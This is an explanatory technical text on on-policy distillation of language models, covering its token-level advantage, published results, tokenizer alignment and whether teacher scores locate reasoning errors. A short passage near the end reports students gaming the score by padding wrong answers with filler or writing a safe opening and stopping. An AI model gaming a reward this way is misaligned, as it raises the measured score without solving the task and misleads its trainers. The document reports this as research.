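On-policy distillation (OPD) takes its scores from an existing language model, whereas implicit PRMs and token-level verifiers have to learn theirs from final answers. A student model writes an answer, and a teacher, usually a stronger model, computes its own probability for each token. Training then makes the student more likely to write tokens that the teacher gave a higher probability than the student did, and less likely to write those it gave a lower one.

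"On-policy" means that the student learns from text it wrote itself. In ordinary distillation, which is off-policy, the student imitates answers that the teacher wrote. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 article by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, compares three training methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning on final answers is like playing without a coach and finding out only who won. Ordinary distillation is like watching a grandmaster, whose games seldom reach the positions a beginner gets into. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade each of the beginner's own moves.

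The article calls OPD similar to process reward modelling, and the method seems to avoid all three of the problems that led DeepSeek's researchers to drop PRMs from R1. Nobody has to define a step, because a language model gives a probability to every token. OPD also doesn't require anyone to judge whether a step is correct, and pure OPD doesn't even need the final answer. The method has no separate reward model to train and keep up to date. Thinking Machines Lab even calls the reward "unhackable", in the sense that a good score always corresponds to text to which the teacher gives a high probability.

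### From racing games to language models

The idea is older than language models. A program that learns to drive by copying an expert trains mostly on well-driven laps. Once it drifts towards the edge of the track, it faces a situation the expert never demonstrated, so it makes more mistakes and drifts further. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced an algorithm called DAgger to address this problem. The learner drives, the expert supplies the right action for each situation the learner reaches, and the learner trains on those corrections. DAgger worked on a 3D racing game, Super Tux Kart, with a human expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert.

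A language model that imitates a teacher's solutions has the same weakness. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, the rest of its answer continues from a prefix unlike those in its training data. Such errors can compound more in longer answers.

Two papers applied this remedy to language models. *MiniLLM* (2023) trained students on their own text to minimize the reverse KL, a measure of how far the student's probabilities lie from the teacher's. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) compared training on student-written text with training on fixed answers. In one experiment on GSM8K, the teacher and student were both FLAN-T5 Large models, but only the teacher had been trained on the GSM8K training problems. The teacher scored 20.5%, and the student scored 14.4% before distillation. The distilled students scored higher than the teacher, and those trained on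 their own text scored highest.

The accuracies were low by later standards. The method drew wide attention only after the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, applied it to models that reason at length.

### The procedure

Thinking Machines Lab built OPD on top of an ordinary reinforcement-learning program by replacing the reward. One round of training has four steps:

1. The student samples answers to a batch of problems, and the program records the probability the student gave to each token it wrote.
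2. The teacher processes each problem and answer in a single pass and returns its own probability for each of those tokens. It writes nothing itself.
3. The program subtracts the student's log-probability from the teacher's at every token.
4. The difference becomes the token's advantage, and the program updates the student as it would in any other reinforcement learning.

Let $\pi_\theta$ be the student, $\pi_T$ the teacher and $y_{<t}$ the problem and all the text before token $t$. If the student gave the token a probability of $p_t=\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})$ and the teacher gave it $q_t=\pi_T(y_t\mid y_{<t})$, the advantage is

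$$A_t=\log q_t-\log p_t$$

This is a log-ratio of two models' probabilities, like the token reward of an implicit PRM, but here neither model has learned anything from outcome labels for the purpose. Suppose the student writes three tokens:

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Third | 0.40 | 0.80 | +0.69 |

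The update strongly discourages the first token, leaves the second alone and mildly encourages the third. GRPO would have given all three the same advantage.

These scores relate to the reverse KL as follows. At a given prefix, the reverse KL is the average gap between the two log-probabilities over every token $v$ that the student might write next, weighted by the student's own probabilities:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)=\sum_v \pi_\theta(v\mid y_{<t})\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_T(v\mid y_{<t})}$$

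The reverse KL is zero if the two models agree and positive otherwise. In a simple example, only two tokens are possible at the first position. The student gives them probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, and the teacher gives them 0.03 and 0.97. The student draws the first token 60% of the time, for an advantage of −3.00, and the second 40% of the time, for an advantage of +0.89. The average advantage is −1.44, so the reverse KL is 1.44. The negative of a single sampled token's advantage is therefore an estimate of the disagreement that is noisy but correct on average.

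The forward KL instead weights the gap by the teacher's probabilities, which penalises a student for missing anything the teacher might write. A small student can't always cover all of that, and *MiniLLM* argues that trying to do so makes it spread probability onto text the teacher would never produce. The reverse KL lets the student concentrate on the teacher's main continuations and ignore the rare ones.

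Advantage in earlier sections meant a change in the chance of reaching the right answer, but in OPD a token's advantage measures disagreement with the teacher model, so a sound but unusual phrase can also score badly.

### Why each token answers only for itself

In reinforcement learning, a token usually gets credit or blame for later rewards as well as its own. A discount factor between 0 and 1 sets how much the later rewards count. Thinking Machines Lab set it to zero, so each token's score depends only on the probabilities that the student and teacher assign to that token.

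This simplifies the natural objective, which Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe as the reverse KL between whole answers. The update for that objective multiplies the log-probability of an answer by the sum of all the differences in it. Since a token can't influence the text before it, only its own difference and the later ones matter for it on average. If the three tokens in the table were a complete answer, their advantages would be about −2.3, +0.69 and +0.69. The second token, on which the models agree exactly, would be encouraged because of the token after it, whereas a discount of zero keeps its advantage at 0.

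Thinking Machines Lab grants that a positive discount is more mathematically correct, but found that it didn't improve performance in practice. With a zero discount, training also doesn't need finished answers. The program can stop a rollout after a few thousand tokens and still score every token, whereas an outcome reward can't be computed until the answer is finished.

A drawback of this scoring is that a token isn't penalized for later errors it causes. A student might start a method that the teacher could carry out easily but that the student usually gets wrong. The teacher gives the opening tokens of that method a high probability, so they score well, and only the later mistakes are penalized. The provers of Setlur and colleagues raise a similar difficulty, since the right way to start depends on which model has to finish the solution.

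### The ice-cube problem

Thinking Machines Lab illustrates the scores with a question from SimpleBench, a set of problems that need everyday common sense. The question is about ice cubes in a frying pan, and the correct answer is zero because they melt. The student, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, treated it as pure arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, answered correctly.

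The teacher gave the largest penalties to tokens that began phrases that led the student into error. It gave the wrong final answer almost no penalty, because that answer was fully predictable from the preceding work. This resembles the labels that Lightman and colleagues collected, which stop at the first mistake, but here nobody had divided the text into steps or told the teacher to look for an error.

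The example also shows that a score near zero means the teacher would probably have continued the same way from that prefix, even if the prefix is already wrong and the continuation is false. Thinking Machines Lab chose this one answer as an illustration, so it doesn't establish how often the penalties fall on the right tokens.

### Qwen3: distillation against reinforcement learning

The Qwen team trained six smaller models by distillation instead of putting each one through the four training stages of its largest models. First the small models imitated answers written by larger ones. Then they wrote their own answers, and training moved their token probabilities towards those of a teacher with 32 or 235 billion parameters.

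To measure the benefit, the researchers took an 8-billion-parameter model that had completed the first phase and trained one copy further with reinforcement learning and another with OPD. Both runs used only mathematics and programming problems. LiveCodeBench tests programming, and GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

| Training of the 8B model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
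|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of teacher answers only | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | – |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then OPD | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation scored higher on every benchmark with a tenth of the compute. Both runs started from the same checkpoint, so a better starting point can't explain the gap.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* adds that OPD widened the range of problems the model could solve, while reinforcement learning didn't. With OPD, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME 2025. Each exam has 30 problems, so the claim is based on one additional problem per exam.

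The comparison doesn't show whether token scores from a teacher are better than step scores from a judge, because the alternative to OPD was reinforcement learning without a PRM. The 1,800 hours also exclude the time spent training the teacher, which had itself been through reinforcement learning. Leaving that time out is reasonable for a company that wants six small models and has already built the large ones, but anyone without a suitable teacher would also have to train one.

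### Thinking Machines Lab's replication

Thinking Machines Lab repeated the experiment with public tools. It first trained Qwen3-8B-Base to imitate answers to 400,000 prompts, which brought the model to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of OPD then raised its score to 70%. These steps used about 77,000 prompts, with four answers to each.

The lab used Qwen3-8B as the teacher, according to a note in the article, although the article presents Qwen3-32B in that role. The smaller model worked slightly better, and the lab calculated the costs as if it had used the larger one. The teacher therefore had the same number of parameters as the student and was ahead only because Qwen had already given it the full post-training that the student lacked.

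The lab estimates that reaching 70% by further imitation would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute as OPD. The lower figure assumes the teacher's written answers already exist, and the higher one includes the compute needed to generate them. The lab never ran the longer imitation training, but extrapolated the trend from 400,000 prompts to about two million. It took its figures for reinforcement learning from Qwen's report.

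A second experiment gives a cleaner comparison because the teacher and student started from the same model. The lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, then used the resulting model to teach a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B-Base. The student only had to recover what reinforcement learning had added. It matched the teacher's AIME score in fewer than ten steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, a 7- to 10-fold reduction. The lab estimates that OPD needs 50 to 100 times less computation overall, because it also allows shorter answers and smaller batches.

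Thinking Machines Lab attributes the speed to the amount of information in the feedback. A right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit per answer, however long the answer is, while the information in a teacher's scores grows with the number of tokens. The lab concludes that process supervision and other dense rewards could make learning about ten times as efficient.

The experiment does not establish that conclusion, because the two runs differed in what the feedback contained as well as how often it arrived. With reinforcement learning, the model had to discover a better way of solving the problems, while with OPD it could copy a teacher that could already solve them. The lab makes the same point when it says that reinforcement learning spends most of its computation on search. Isolating the effect of density would require keeping the teacher and varying only how finely its scores are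 divided, for instance by adding them up over each line or over the whole answer.

Another result supports the idea that the student learns far more from the teacher than correct answers. The lab trained the student on a single problem, which asks for the limit of $\sqrt{x}\,(\sqrt[3]{x+1}-\sqrt[3]{x-1})$ as $x$ goes to infinity. After 20 training steps of 256 answers each, the student roughly matched the teacher on AIME 2024. Training with outcome rewards on one repeated problem often leads a model to memorise the answer. Here the student seems to have learned a general way of reasoning, since nothing in the problem itself would help with the exam.

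### Use by AI developers in 2026

By 2026 several developers had made OPD a regular part of training, mostly for a different purpose from Qwen's. When developers train one model on mathematics, then programming, then conversation, each stage often damages skills the model learned earlier. OPD can repair or prevent this damage.

Thinking Machines Lab had tried the repair on a small scale. It trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of internal company documents and chat data, which lowered the model's score on an instruction-following test from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation with the original Qwen3-8B as teacher then raised the score to 83%. The score on questions about the documents also rose, from 36% to 41%, so the student kept the new knowledge.

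*GLM-5* (2026), the report on a Chinese model for programming and agent tasks, describes the same remedy as the last stage of training. The teachers are the model's own checkpoints from the end of earlier stages, and each one scores answers to problems from its own stage. The difference between the teacher's and the student's log-probabilities replaces the advantage in GRPO, so this stage needs only one answer per problem, whereas the reasoning stage needed 32 to compute a baseline.

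The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from Xiaomi, describes a way to avoid the conflict. The developers trained separate specialists for tasks such as search, programming and mathematics, mainly with reinforcement learning, and then distilled them into one student. The specialist for a problem's domain scores the student's answer. By default, the student's advantage also includes a term for the outcome. The table shows some of the results.

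| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

The student matched or passed its best teacher on eight of the twelve benchmarks the report lists. In web search, it closed less than a third of the gap to its best teacher, contrary to the report's claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in all domains. In creative writing, the best teacher was the student itself before distillation, and the student got worse.

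*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces DeepSeek's earlier mixed reinforcement learning stage, which covered many kinds of task at once, with OPD from more than ten specialists, each trained by fine-tuning and then GRPO. According to the report, this avoids the performance losses that often result from mixed reinforcement learning or from averaging the specialists' weights.

The company that gave up PRMs now trains its main models with a score on every token, but it didn't solve the credit-assignment problem that PRMs were meant to solve. The specialists were still trained with GRPO, which gives a whole answer one advantage. OPD then uses the per-token scores to pass on what the specialists learned.

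Developers apply OPD at different points in training. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), on a model meant to run on personal devices, reports that OPD from a larger model consistently improved the results of subsequent reinforcement learning. *Micius-Flash* (2026), on a model for engineering work, uses four specialist teachers but replaces the reverse KL with the forward KL. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists two more systems, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2, whose public descriptions are less detailed.

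These reports come from developers who were describing their own products and changed many things at once. They are good evidence that OPD works well enough for expensive training runs, but they can't show how much of a model's performance is due to it. *OPD Support in Miles*, from the open-source group LMSYS, describes a smaller test that better isolates the teacher's signal. The teacher was a Qwen3.5 model trained with reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems in fewer words, and the student was the same model before that training. The task reward was zero throughout. The student's answers shrank from about 18,600 tokens to mostly between 5,500 and 6,700, close to the teacher's average of 6,248, and its score on held-out problems rose from 0.846 to 0.895. Scores on single tokens were therefore enough to transfer brevity, which is a property of the whole answer.

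### Getting the teacher's probabilities

OPD requires the teacher's probability for text that the student wrote. Anyone who can run an open-weight model can compute this, and Thinking Machines Lab points out that any such model trained to follow instructions can therefore act as a reward model. A commercial service that returns only text doesn't provide these probabilities. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) works around this by asking the teacher for a brief solution and then for expansions of it. The student learns from these worked solutions but gets no scores on its own tokens, so the method is not a form of OPD.

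Computing the probabilities takes fairly little work because the teacher processes all the tokens of an answer in one pass, while the student has to generate them one at a time. LMSYS found that generating the student's answers was the most computationally demanding part.

Developers also have to choose how many of the teacher's probabilities to use at each position. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, distinguish three versions:

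- Sampled-token OPD uses only the token the student wrote, as in the procedure above. This is the cheapest and most common version.
- Top-k OPD compares the two models on a short list of candidates, such as the tokens the student considers most probable.
- Full-vocabulary OPD compares them on every token in the vocabulary.

*DeepSeek-V4* rejects the sampled-token version because its noise often made training unstable. In the earlier two-token example, that version returns −3.00 or +0.89 depending on which token is sampled, while the full comparison gives the reverse KL of 1.44 every time.

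The full comparison takes a lot of storage. DeepSeek-V4 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so one teacher's scores for a 10,000-token answer come to about 1.28 billion numbers. DeepSeek's researchers instead store the output of the teacher's last internal layer and recompute the scores from it when needed. In their largest model, this output has 7,168 numbers per token, which reduces the storage for the same answer to about 72 million numbers. *Micius-Flash* keeps the scores for the teacher's 32 most probable tokens and groups the rest into one category.

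Sampled-token OPD also requires the student to sometimes write the kind of text the teacher would write, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. This is why the Qwen team and Thinking Machines Lab both began with imitation, which can introduce new tokens and habits, and then used OPD to refine them. Li and colleagues found that even with that preparation, a stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student.

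### When the two models divide text differently

The subtraction in step 3 requires both models to use the same tokens. Models from one family usually share a tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens, but models from different families often don't. The student's tokenizer might split 420 into "4" and "20", while the teacher's splits it into "42" and "0". The teacher then has no probability for the student's token "20" in that position.

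Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier*, find the shortest stretches of text at whose ends both tokenizers have a boundary. In this example the stretch is the whole number 420. They add up each model's log-probabilities over the stretch and share out the teacher's total in proportion to the student's log-probabilities. If $L_T$ and $L_S$ are the two totals and $p_i$ is the student's probability for token $i$, the token's advantage is

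$$A_i=\left(\frac{L_T}{L_S}-1\right)\log p_i$$

Suppose the student assigned its two tokens probabilities of 0.50 and 0.20, for a joint probability of 0.10, and the teacher assigned its own two tokens a joint probability of 0.40. The student's tokens then get +0.42 and +0.97, which add up to +1.39, the difference between the two joint log-probabilities. The token to which the student gave the lower probability gets the larger share, but this split is a convention because the teacher supplies only the total.

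Niu and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to teach a Llama model of the same size that had already learned from worked solutions. The Llama model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 35.1 to 40.7, while two earlier methods for mismatched tokenizers reached 35.7 and 35.9. Those methods don't train on the student's own text, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of on-policy training from that of the new tokenizer alignment.

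A simpler approach is to use only the tokens that match. *SimpleOPD* (2026) gives a teacher score to tokens that cover exactly the same characters in both tokenizations. For every other token it substitutes the student's own log-probability, which makes the advantage zero. *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation* (2026) likewise compares the models only where one student token corresponds to one teacher token. *SimCT* (2026) argues that exact matching discards a large part of the teacher's signal, so it compares the models on short runs of tokens that both can produce. It argues that these runs should be as short as the two tokenizers allow, because longer ones hide useful differences between student and teacher.

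*CAST* (2026) assigns credit to longer units, which are chunks of six aligned tokens by default. Even when the teacher and student share a tokenizer, it uses fixed-length chunks or cuts at punctuation marks, much like the formatting rules that some PRMs use. So researchers who score tokens also disagree about how large the unit should be. A badly placed cut does less harm here than when a judge must decide whether a step is valid, because a program can add up log-probabilities over any stretch of text.

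## Whether a teacher's token scores find reasoning errors

OPD can improve a student, but that doesn't show that the teacher's scores find mistakes. A PRM should measure whether the reasoning is correct or likely to lead to a correct answer. A teacher's token score only measures whether the teacher was more or less likely than the student to write the same token. In Thinking Machines Lab's ice-cube example, the largest penalties fell where the student went wrong, but the example covers only one answer.

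### Likelihood and correctness

A teacher can penalise something harmless. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, gives the example of a bookshelf problem where some of the differences between teacher and student are only stylistic, such as writing "four" or "4". Suppose the student gives "four" a probability of 0.50 and the teacher, which is more likely to write digits, gives it 0.05. The token's score is log(0.05/0.50), or −2.30. If the student later writes a wrong number, and the student gave that number a probability of 0.50 while the teacher gave it 0.20, the score is only −0.92. Training would then discourage the harmless word more strongly than the mistake.

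A teacher can also fail to penalize a false statement. In the earlier attempt to add the numbers from 1 to 20, the student wrongly says that there are 20 pairs, multiplies 20 by 21 and answers 420. Once the student has written "20 × 21 =", a good teacher will give 420 as high a probability as the student does, so the false answer gets a score near zero. This helps to locate the first error, provided that the teacher penalized the incorrect "20" when it first appeared. If the teacher tends to make the same mistake, there may be no large penalty anywhere in the solution.

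The most direct test would be to run OPD teachers on solutions with labelled errors, as ProcessBench does for PRMs. Researchers have mostly used less direct tests, such as checking whether a teacher gives better scores to correct answers than to incorrect ones.

### Right and wrong answers

In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues averaged the token scores over each answer written by R1-Distill-1.5B, a small DeepSeek model. The teachers were JustRL-1.5B, which is the same model after further reinforcement learning, and R1-Distill-7B, a larger model from the same family. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the correct one had the better average 73% of the time with JustRL-1.5B as the teacher and 75% with R1-Distill-7B, compared with 50% for guessing.

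The scores therefore carry some information about correctness, but that information didn't determine which teacher was useful. Training with JustRL-1.5B closed more than 80% of the gap between student and teacher, while training with R1-Distill-7B brought no improvement. Li, Zuo and colleagues suspect that the larger teacher's scores push the student in different directions at different tokens and partly cancel out, but they haven't verified this.

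They conclude that OPD works when the teacher reasons in a similar way to the student and can teach it something new. In their most revealing experiment, JustRL-1.5B was the student and its earlier version, R1-Distill-1.5B, was the teacher. The student lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. It fell to about the same level when R1-Distill-7B was the teacher, even though that model scores slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B on the benchmarks. If token scores mainly measured correctness, a slightly better model shouldn't have made the student much worse.

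A teacher's token scores can favor wrong answers. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model without the usual post-training, and compared the average scores of its correct and incorrect answers. With their strongest teacher, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model further trained with GRPO, incorrect answers scored higher on average throughout training. With a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher trained in the same way, incorrect answers scored higher at first, but correct answers later overtook them.

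OPD with the stronger teacher still raised the student's average on seven benchmarks from 4.5 to 26.7, while OPD with the weaker teacher raised it to 28.1. The paper's text describes a much worse outcome, with accuracy on AIME 2025 staying near 2%, but its results table gives 9.4% for plain OPD and 13.5% for a version that limits extreme scores. It is therefore unclear how much harm the misleading scores did.

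Wang and colleagues blame the large difference between how the teacher and the student write. This explanation fits the positive result from Li, Zuo and colleagues, whose student came from the same model family as its teachers. It also fits a second experiment by Wang and colleagues, which used the post-trained Qwen3-1.7B as the student. In that experiment, the stronger teacher did better on three of four competition sets, but by more than a point on only one.

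If OPD worked by finding errors, a teacher should be most useful on problems it can solve. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* with two students and two teachers for each. They assembled 7,000 problems that both teachers solved and 7,000 that both failed, then trained each student on one set or the other. The table shows the change in average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, in percentage points.

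| Student | Teacher | Trained on problems the teachers failed | Trained on problems the teachers solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | +6.1 | +4.4 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-RL-Math | +13.7 | +13.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | +1.2 | +0.2 |

The gains were slightly larger on problems the teachers had failed, so a teacher's usefulness clearly didn't depend on getting the answer right. Each teacher tried each problem only once, so the failed set probably includes some problems it could sometimes solve. A teacher's scores may also identify a mistake in a problem it can't solve.

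Yang and colleagues argue that the student instead learns where to keep several lines of reasoning open and where to commit to one. To test this, they changed where a teacher was uncertain but kept its ranking of tokens. Giving one teacher the uncertainty pattern of a more successful one was enough to improve the student. A student can therefore gain a lot from OPD even if the scores are poor at finding errors.

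### Scores at single tokens

Armandpour and colleagues checked individual tokens against the student's chance of success. At a fork, where the student might write any of several tokens, let $P_j$ be the student's probability of token $j$ and $S_j$ its success rate after writing that token. The update that best improves the student's chances at that fork changes the token's logit (the raw score from which the model computes its probability) in proportion to

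$$P_j\,(S_j-\bar S),\qquad \bar S=\sum_k P_k S_k$$

OPD's update has the same form but uses the log-ratio of the teacher's and student's probabilities instead of the success rate. The researchers measured how well the two updates agree by the cosine of the angle between them, which is +1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose the student is summing the integers from 1 to 20 and is about to write the number of pairs. It gives "10" a probability of 0.30 and "20" a probability of 0.70, and it succeeds 90% of the time after "10" and 25% of the time after "20". Its average success rate is 0.445, so the ideal update raises "10" by about 0.14 and lowers "20" by the same amount. A teacher that gives "10" a probability of 0.80 would also raise "10" and lower "20", so the cosine between its update and the ideal one is +1. A teacher that gives "20" a probability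 above 0.70 would get −1.

The students were Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and the tasks were BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Of the eight teachers, three were larger Qwen3 models and five were the student itself with extra information, such as a worked solution. Estimating the success rates took between 45,000 and 200,000 completions per question, which makes the method impractical for training.

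On average, the agreement was barely positive. The mean cosine on BoolQ was 0.027 for the smaller student and 0.026 for the larger one. If every fork had two options, a mean of 0.027 would correspond to the teacher pushing the right way about 51% of the time. For the three larger Qwen3 models, the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in only three of the twelve combinations of teacher, student and task.

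These averages probably make the teachers look worse than they are. A fork between "four" and "4" can show a small difference in success rate through sampling error alone, and it then counts as much as a fork that decides the answer. Agreement was also higher on incorrect answers. For the larger student on BoolQ, the mean was 0.058 on incorrect answers and 0.001 on correct ones. When the researchers weighted the forks by success rate, the figures for incorrect answers ranged from 0.093 to 0.118 across the two students and tasks. The teacher's token scores are thus more informative when the student's answer is wrong, but they are still a weak guide to any particular token.

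The size of a disagreement between teacher and student hardly helps to identify which disagreements are useful. Armandpour and colleagues found that larger differences went with better agreement, but the correlations were all below 0.05.

Another paper with the main title *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, by Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), tests whether using the teacher's token where the two models disagree helps the student. The student was Qwen3-1.7B and the teacher a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They preferred different next tokens at about 14% of positions. The researchers took 40 failed solutions, replaced the student's token with one from the teacher at a single point of disagreement, and let the student continue. The student succeeded 11.31% of the time, compared with 9.91% when it tried again from the same point without the replacement. The researchers then used all the features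 they had tested to predict which replacements would help. Given one helpful and one unhelpful replacement, the prediction ranked the helpful one higher only 55.4% of the time.

In a second experiment, repeated corrections had a much larger effect. The student solved 200 problems four times each while the teacher replaced some of the student's tokens.

| Tokens replaced | Replacements per solution | Accuracy |
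|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 28.4% |
| Random disagreements | 11 | 32.9% |
| Disagreements where the teacher prefers a word such as "wait" or "but" | 14 | 34.9% |
| Tokens the teacher gives a probability below 0.00001 | 4 | 38.4% |
| About 90% of disagreements | 408 | 74.5% |

The teacher alone scored 76.9%. In the fourth row, four replacements at tokens the teacher gave almost no probability raised the score more than eleven at random positions. At about 25 replacements per solution, choosing the largest disagreements beat random choice by 15 to 18 percentage points. These results are the best evidence that large penalties tend to fall on tokens that matter, but the experiment also supplied a better token each time, so it tested the teacher's replacement tokens as well as its penalties.

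The two findings are compatible. Training uses millions of tokens, so a signal that is only slightly better than chance at each token can add up to a large advantage. Someone who wants to find the mistake in one particular solution has only that solution's tokens to work with.

In *Know When to Stop, Where to Restart*, Gui, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing whether a teacher's token scores locate errors. They studied an agent that handles retail customer requests in the benchmark τ²-bench. In each turn, the agent reasons and then calls a tool. For 267 failed tasks, they identified the first turn in which the agent's action departed from the reference behaviour, and compared the teacher's average log-probability per token before and after that point.

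The average token score fell at the first wrong action and stayed low, even after the researchers removed the general trend over turns. The difference between turns before and after the error was 0.30 standard deviations. If both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, a turn from before the error would score higher than one from after it about 58% of the time. The drop is therefore visible across hundreds of tasks but would be easy to miss in one. To see it, Gui and colleagues had to average the token scores over turns, which are steps whose boundaries come from the task.

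### Long answers

OPD usually sets the discount to zero, so each token's update uses only that token's own score. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can be worth the bias it introduces. The full update multiplies each token's gradient by the sum of its own log-ratio and those of all later tokens, which makes on the order of $T^2$ products for an answer of $T$ tokens. The upper bound on its variance grows as $T^4$, compared with $T^2$ when the discount is zero, so doubling an answer's length multiplies the bound by 16 rather than 4. In a small simulated task, training also became noisier and less stable as later scores were given more weight.

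Fu and colleagues also describe a student that got stuck repeating the same text. The teacher kept giving the repeated tokens a high probability, because text that has repeated several times will probably repeat again. Anyone reading the whole answer would easily see the failure, even though no single token looks wrong.

The scores also become less useful later in an answer. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found, using a 0.6-billion-parameter student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher, that training on only the first 30% of each answer's tokens worked about as well as training on all of them. Training on only the last 30% taught the student very little.

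One explanation is that the student's text drifts away from anything the teacher would have written. Li, Zuo and colleagues had a teacher take over from the student at different points in answers longer than 16,000 tokens. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, its success rate was 37 percentage points above the student's, but after 16,000 tokens the gap was 2 points. *Less is More* (2026) calls this off-policy teacher decay and defines it as the difference between the teacher's accuracy when it starts from the original problem and its accuracy when it continues the student's text.

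This is weaker evidence about error detection than it looks, because the test measures whether the teacher can rescue the answer, and a teacher might recognise a mistake that it can no longer repair. An answer that has run past 16,000 tokens may also be impossible to rescue for other reasons. But teachers' scores do become less discriminating in other ways. *ADWIN* (2026) reports that the teacher's probabilities spread over more candidates later in the student's text. Gui and colleagues found that the teacher's predictions moved closer to the student's within an agent's turn, with the average gap between their log-probabilities falling from 0.62 to 0.37 after the opening.

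A student can also exploit the scores. Wang and colleagues describe runs in which the average score per token rose while accuracy collapsed. Suppose a wrong answer has 100 tokens with a total score of −60, for an average of −0.60. If the student adds 900 tokens of filler that score zero because both models give them the same probability, the average shrinks to −0.06, but the answer is still wrong. In other runs, the student learned to write a safe opening and stop. Text that is likely under the teacher does not always solve the problem, although Thinking Machines Lab called the reward "unhackable" because high scores always go to such text.

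### Adjusting the scores

Some of the problems have simple fixes. Fu and colleagues traced part of the trouble to tokenizers. Their student generated the marker that opens its reasoning as three tokens, but the teacher's tokenizer splits the marker in different places, so the teacher gave a correct marker low scores. Ignoring such tokens produced most of the improvement, raising the student's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 36.4 to 40.7. Comparing the two models over the teacher's most likely tokens, instead of only the token the student generated, raised it to 41.7.

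Other fixes limit the influence of extreme scores. Wang and colleagues tried clipping, which caps the size of a score, and log scaling, which replaces a score of size $a$ with $\log(1+a)$ and keeps its sign. Log scaling turns a score of −10 into −2.4 but hardly changes a score of −0.1. *Stabilizing On-Policy Distillation for MLLM Reasoning with Global Normalization* (Hao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the training batch's average from every score and divides the result by the standard deviation. The position-bias study gives a token less weight the more the two models disagreed earlier in the answer.

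The table gives average benchmark scores. The benchmarks differ between studies, so only the two figures in the same row are comparable.

| Adjustment | Student and teacher | Plain OPD | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, 1.7B GRPO teacher | 28.1 | 28.6 |
| Log scaling | Same | 28.1 | 30.4 |
| Clipping | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, 4B GRPO teacher | 26.7 | 28.1 |
| Log scaling | Same | 26.7 | 26.8 |
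| Normalisation | InternVL3.5-1B, 8B teacher | 31.6 | 32.0 |
| Normalisation | InternVL3.5-2B, 8B teacher | 42.9 | 43.7 |
| Normalisation | InternVL3.5-4B, 8B teacher | 53.9 | 54.5 |
| Less weight after disagreement | Qwen3-4B, 30B teacher | 55.3 | 57.1 |

The gains are mostly small. The position-bias study highlights a 6.9-point improvement on AIME 2025 after ten training steps, but the lead had shrunk to 1.7 points by the end of training. Clipping, log scaling and normalisation can't make a teacher's scores better at separating errors from matters of style, because they never rank a token above one that the teacher scored higher. They mainly stop a few extreme scores from dominating the update. Hao and colleagues saw a gradient spike under plain OPD that normalisation prevented.

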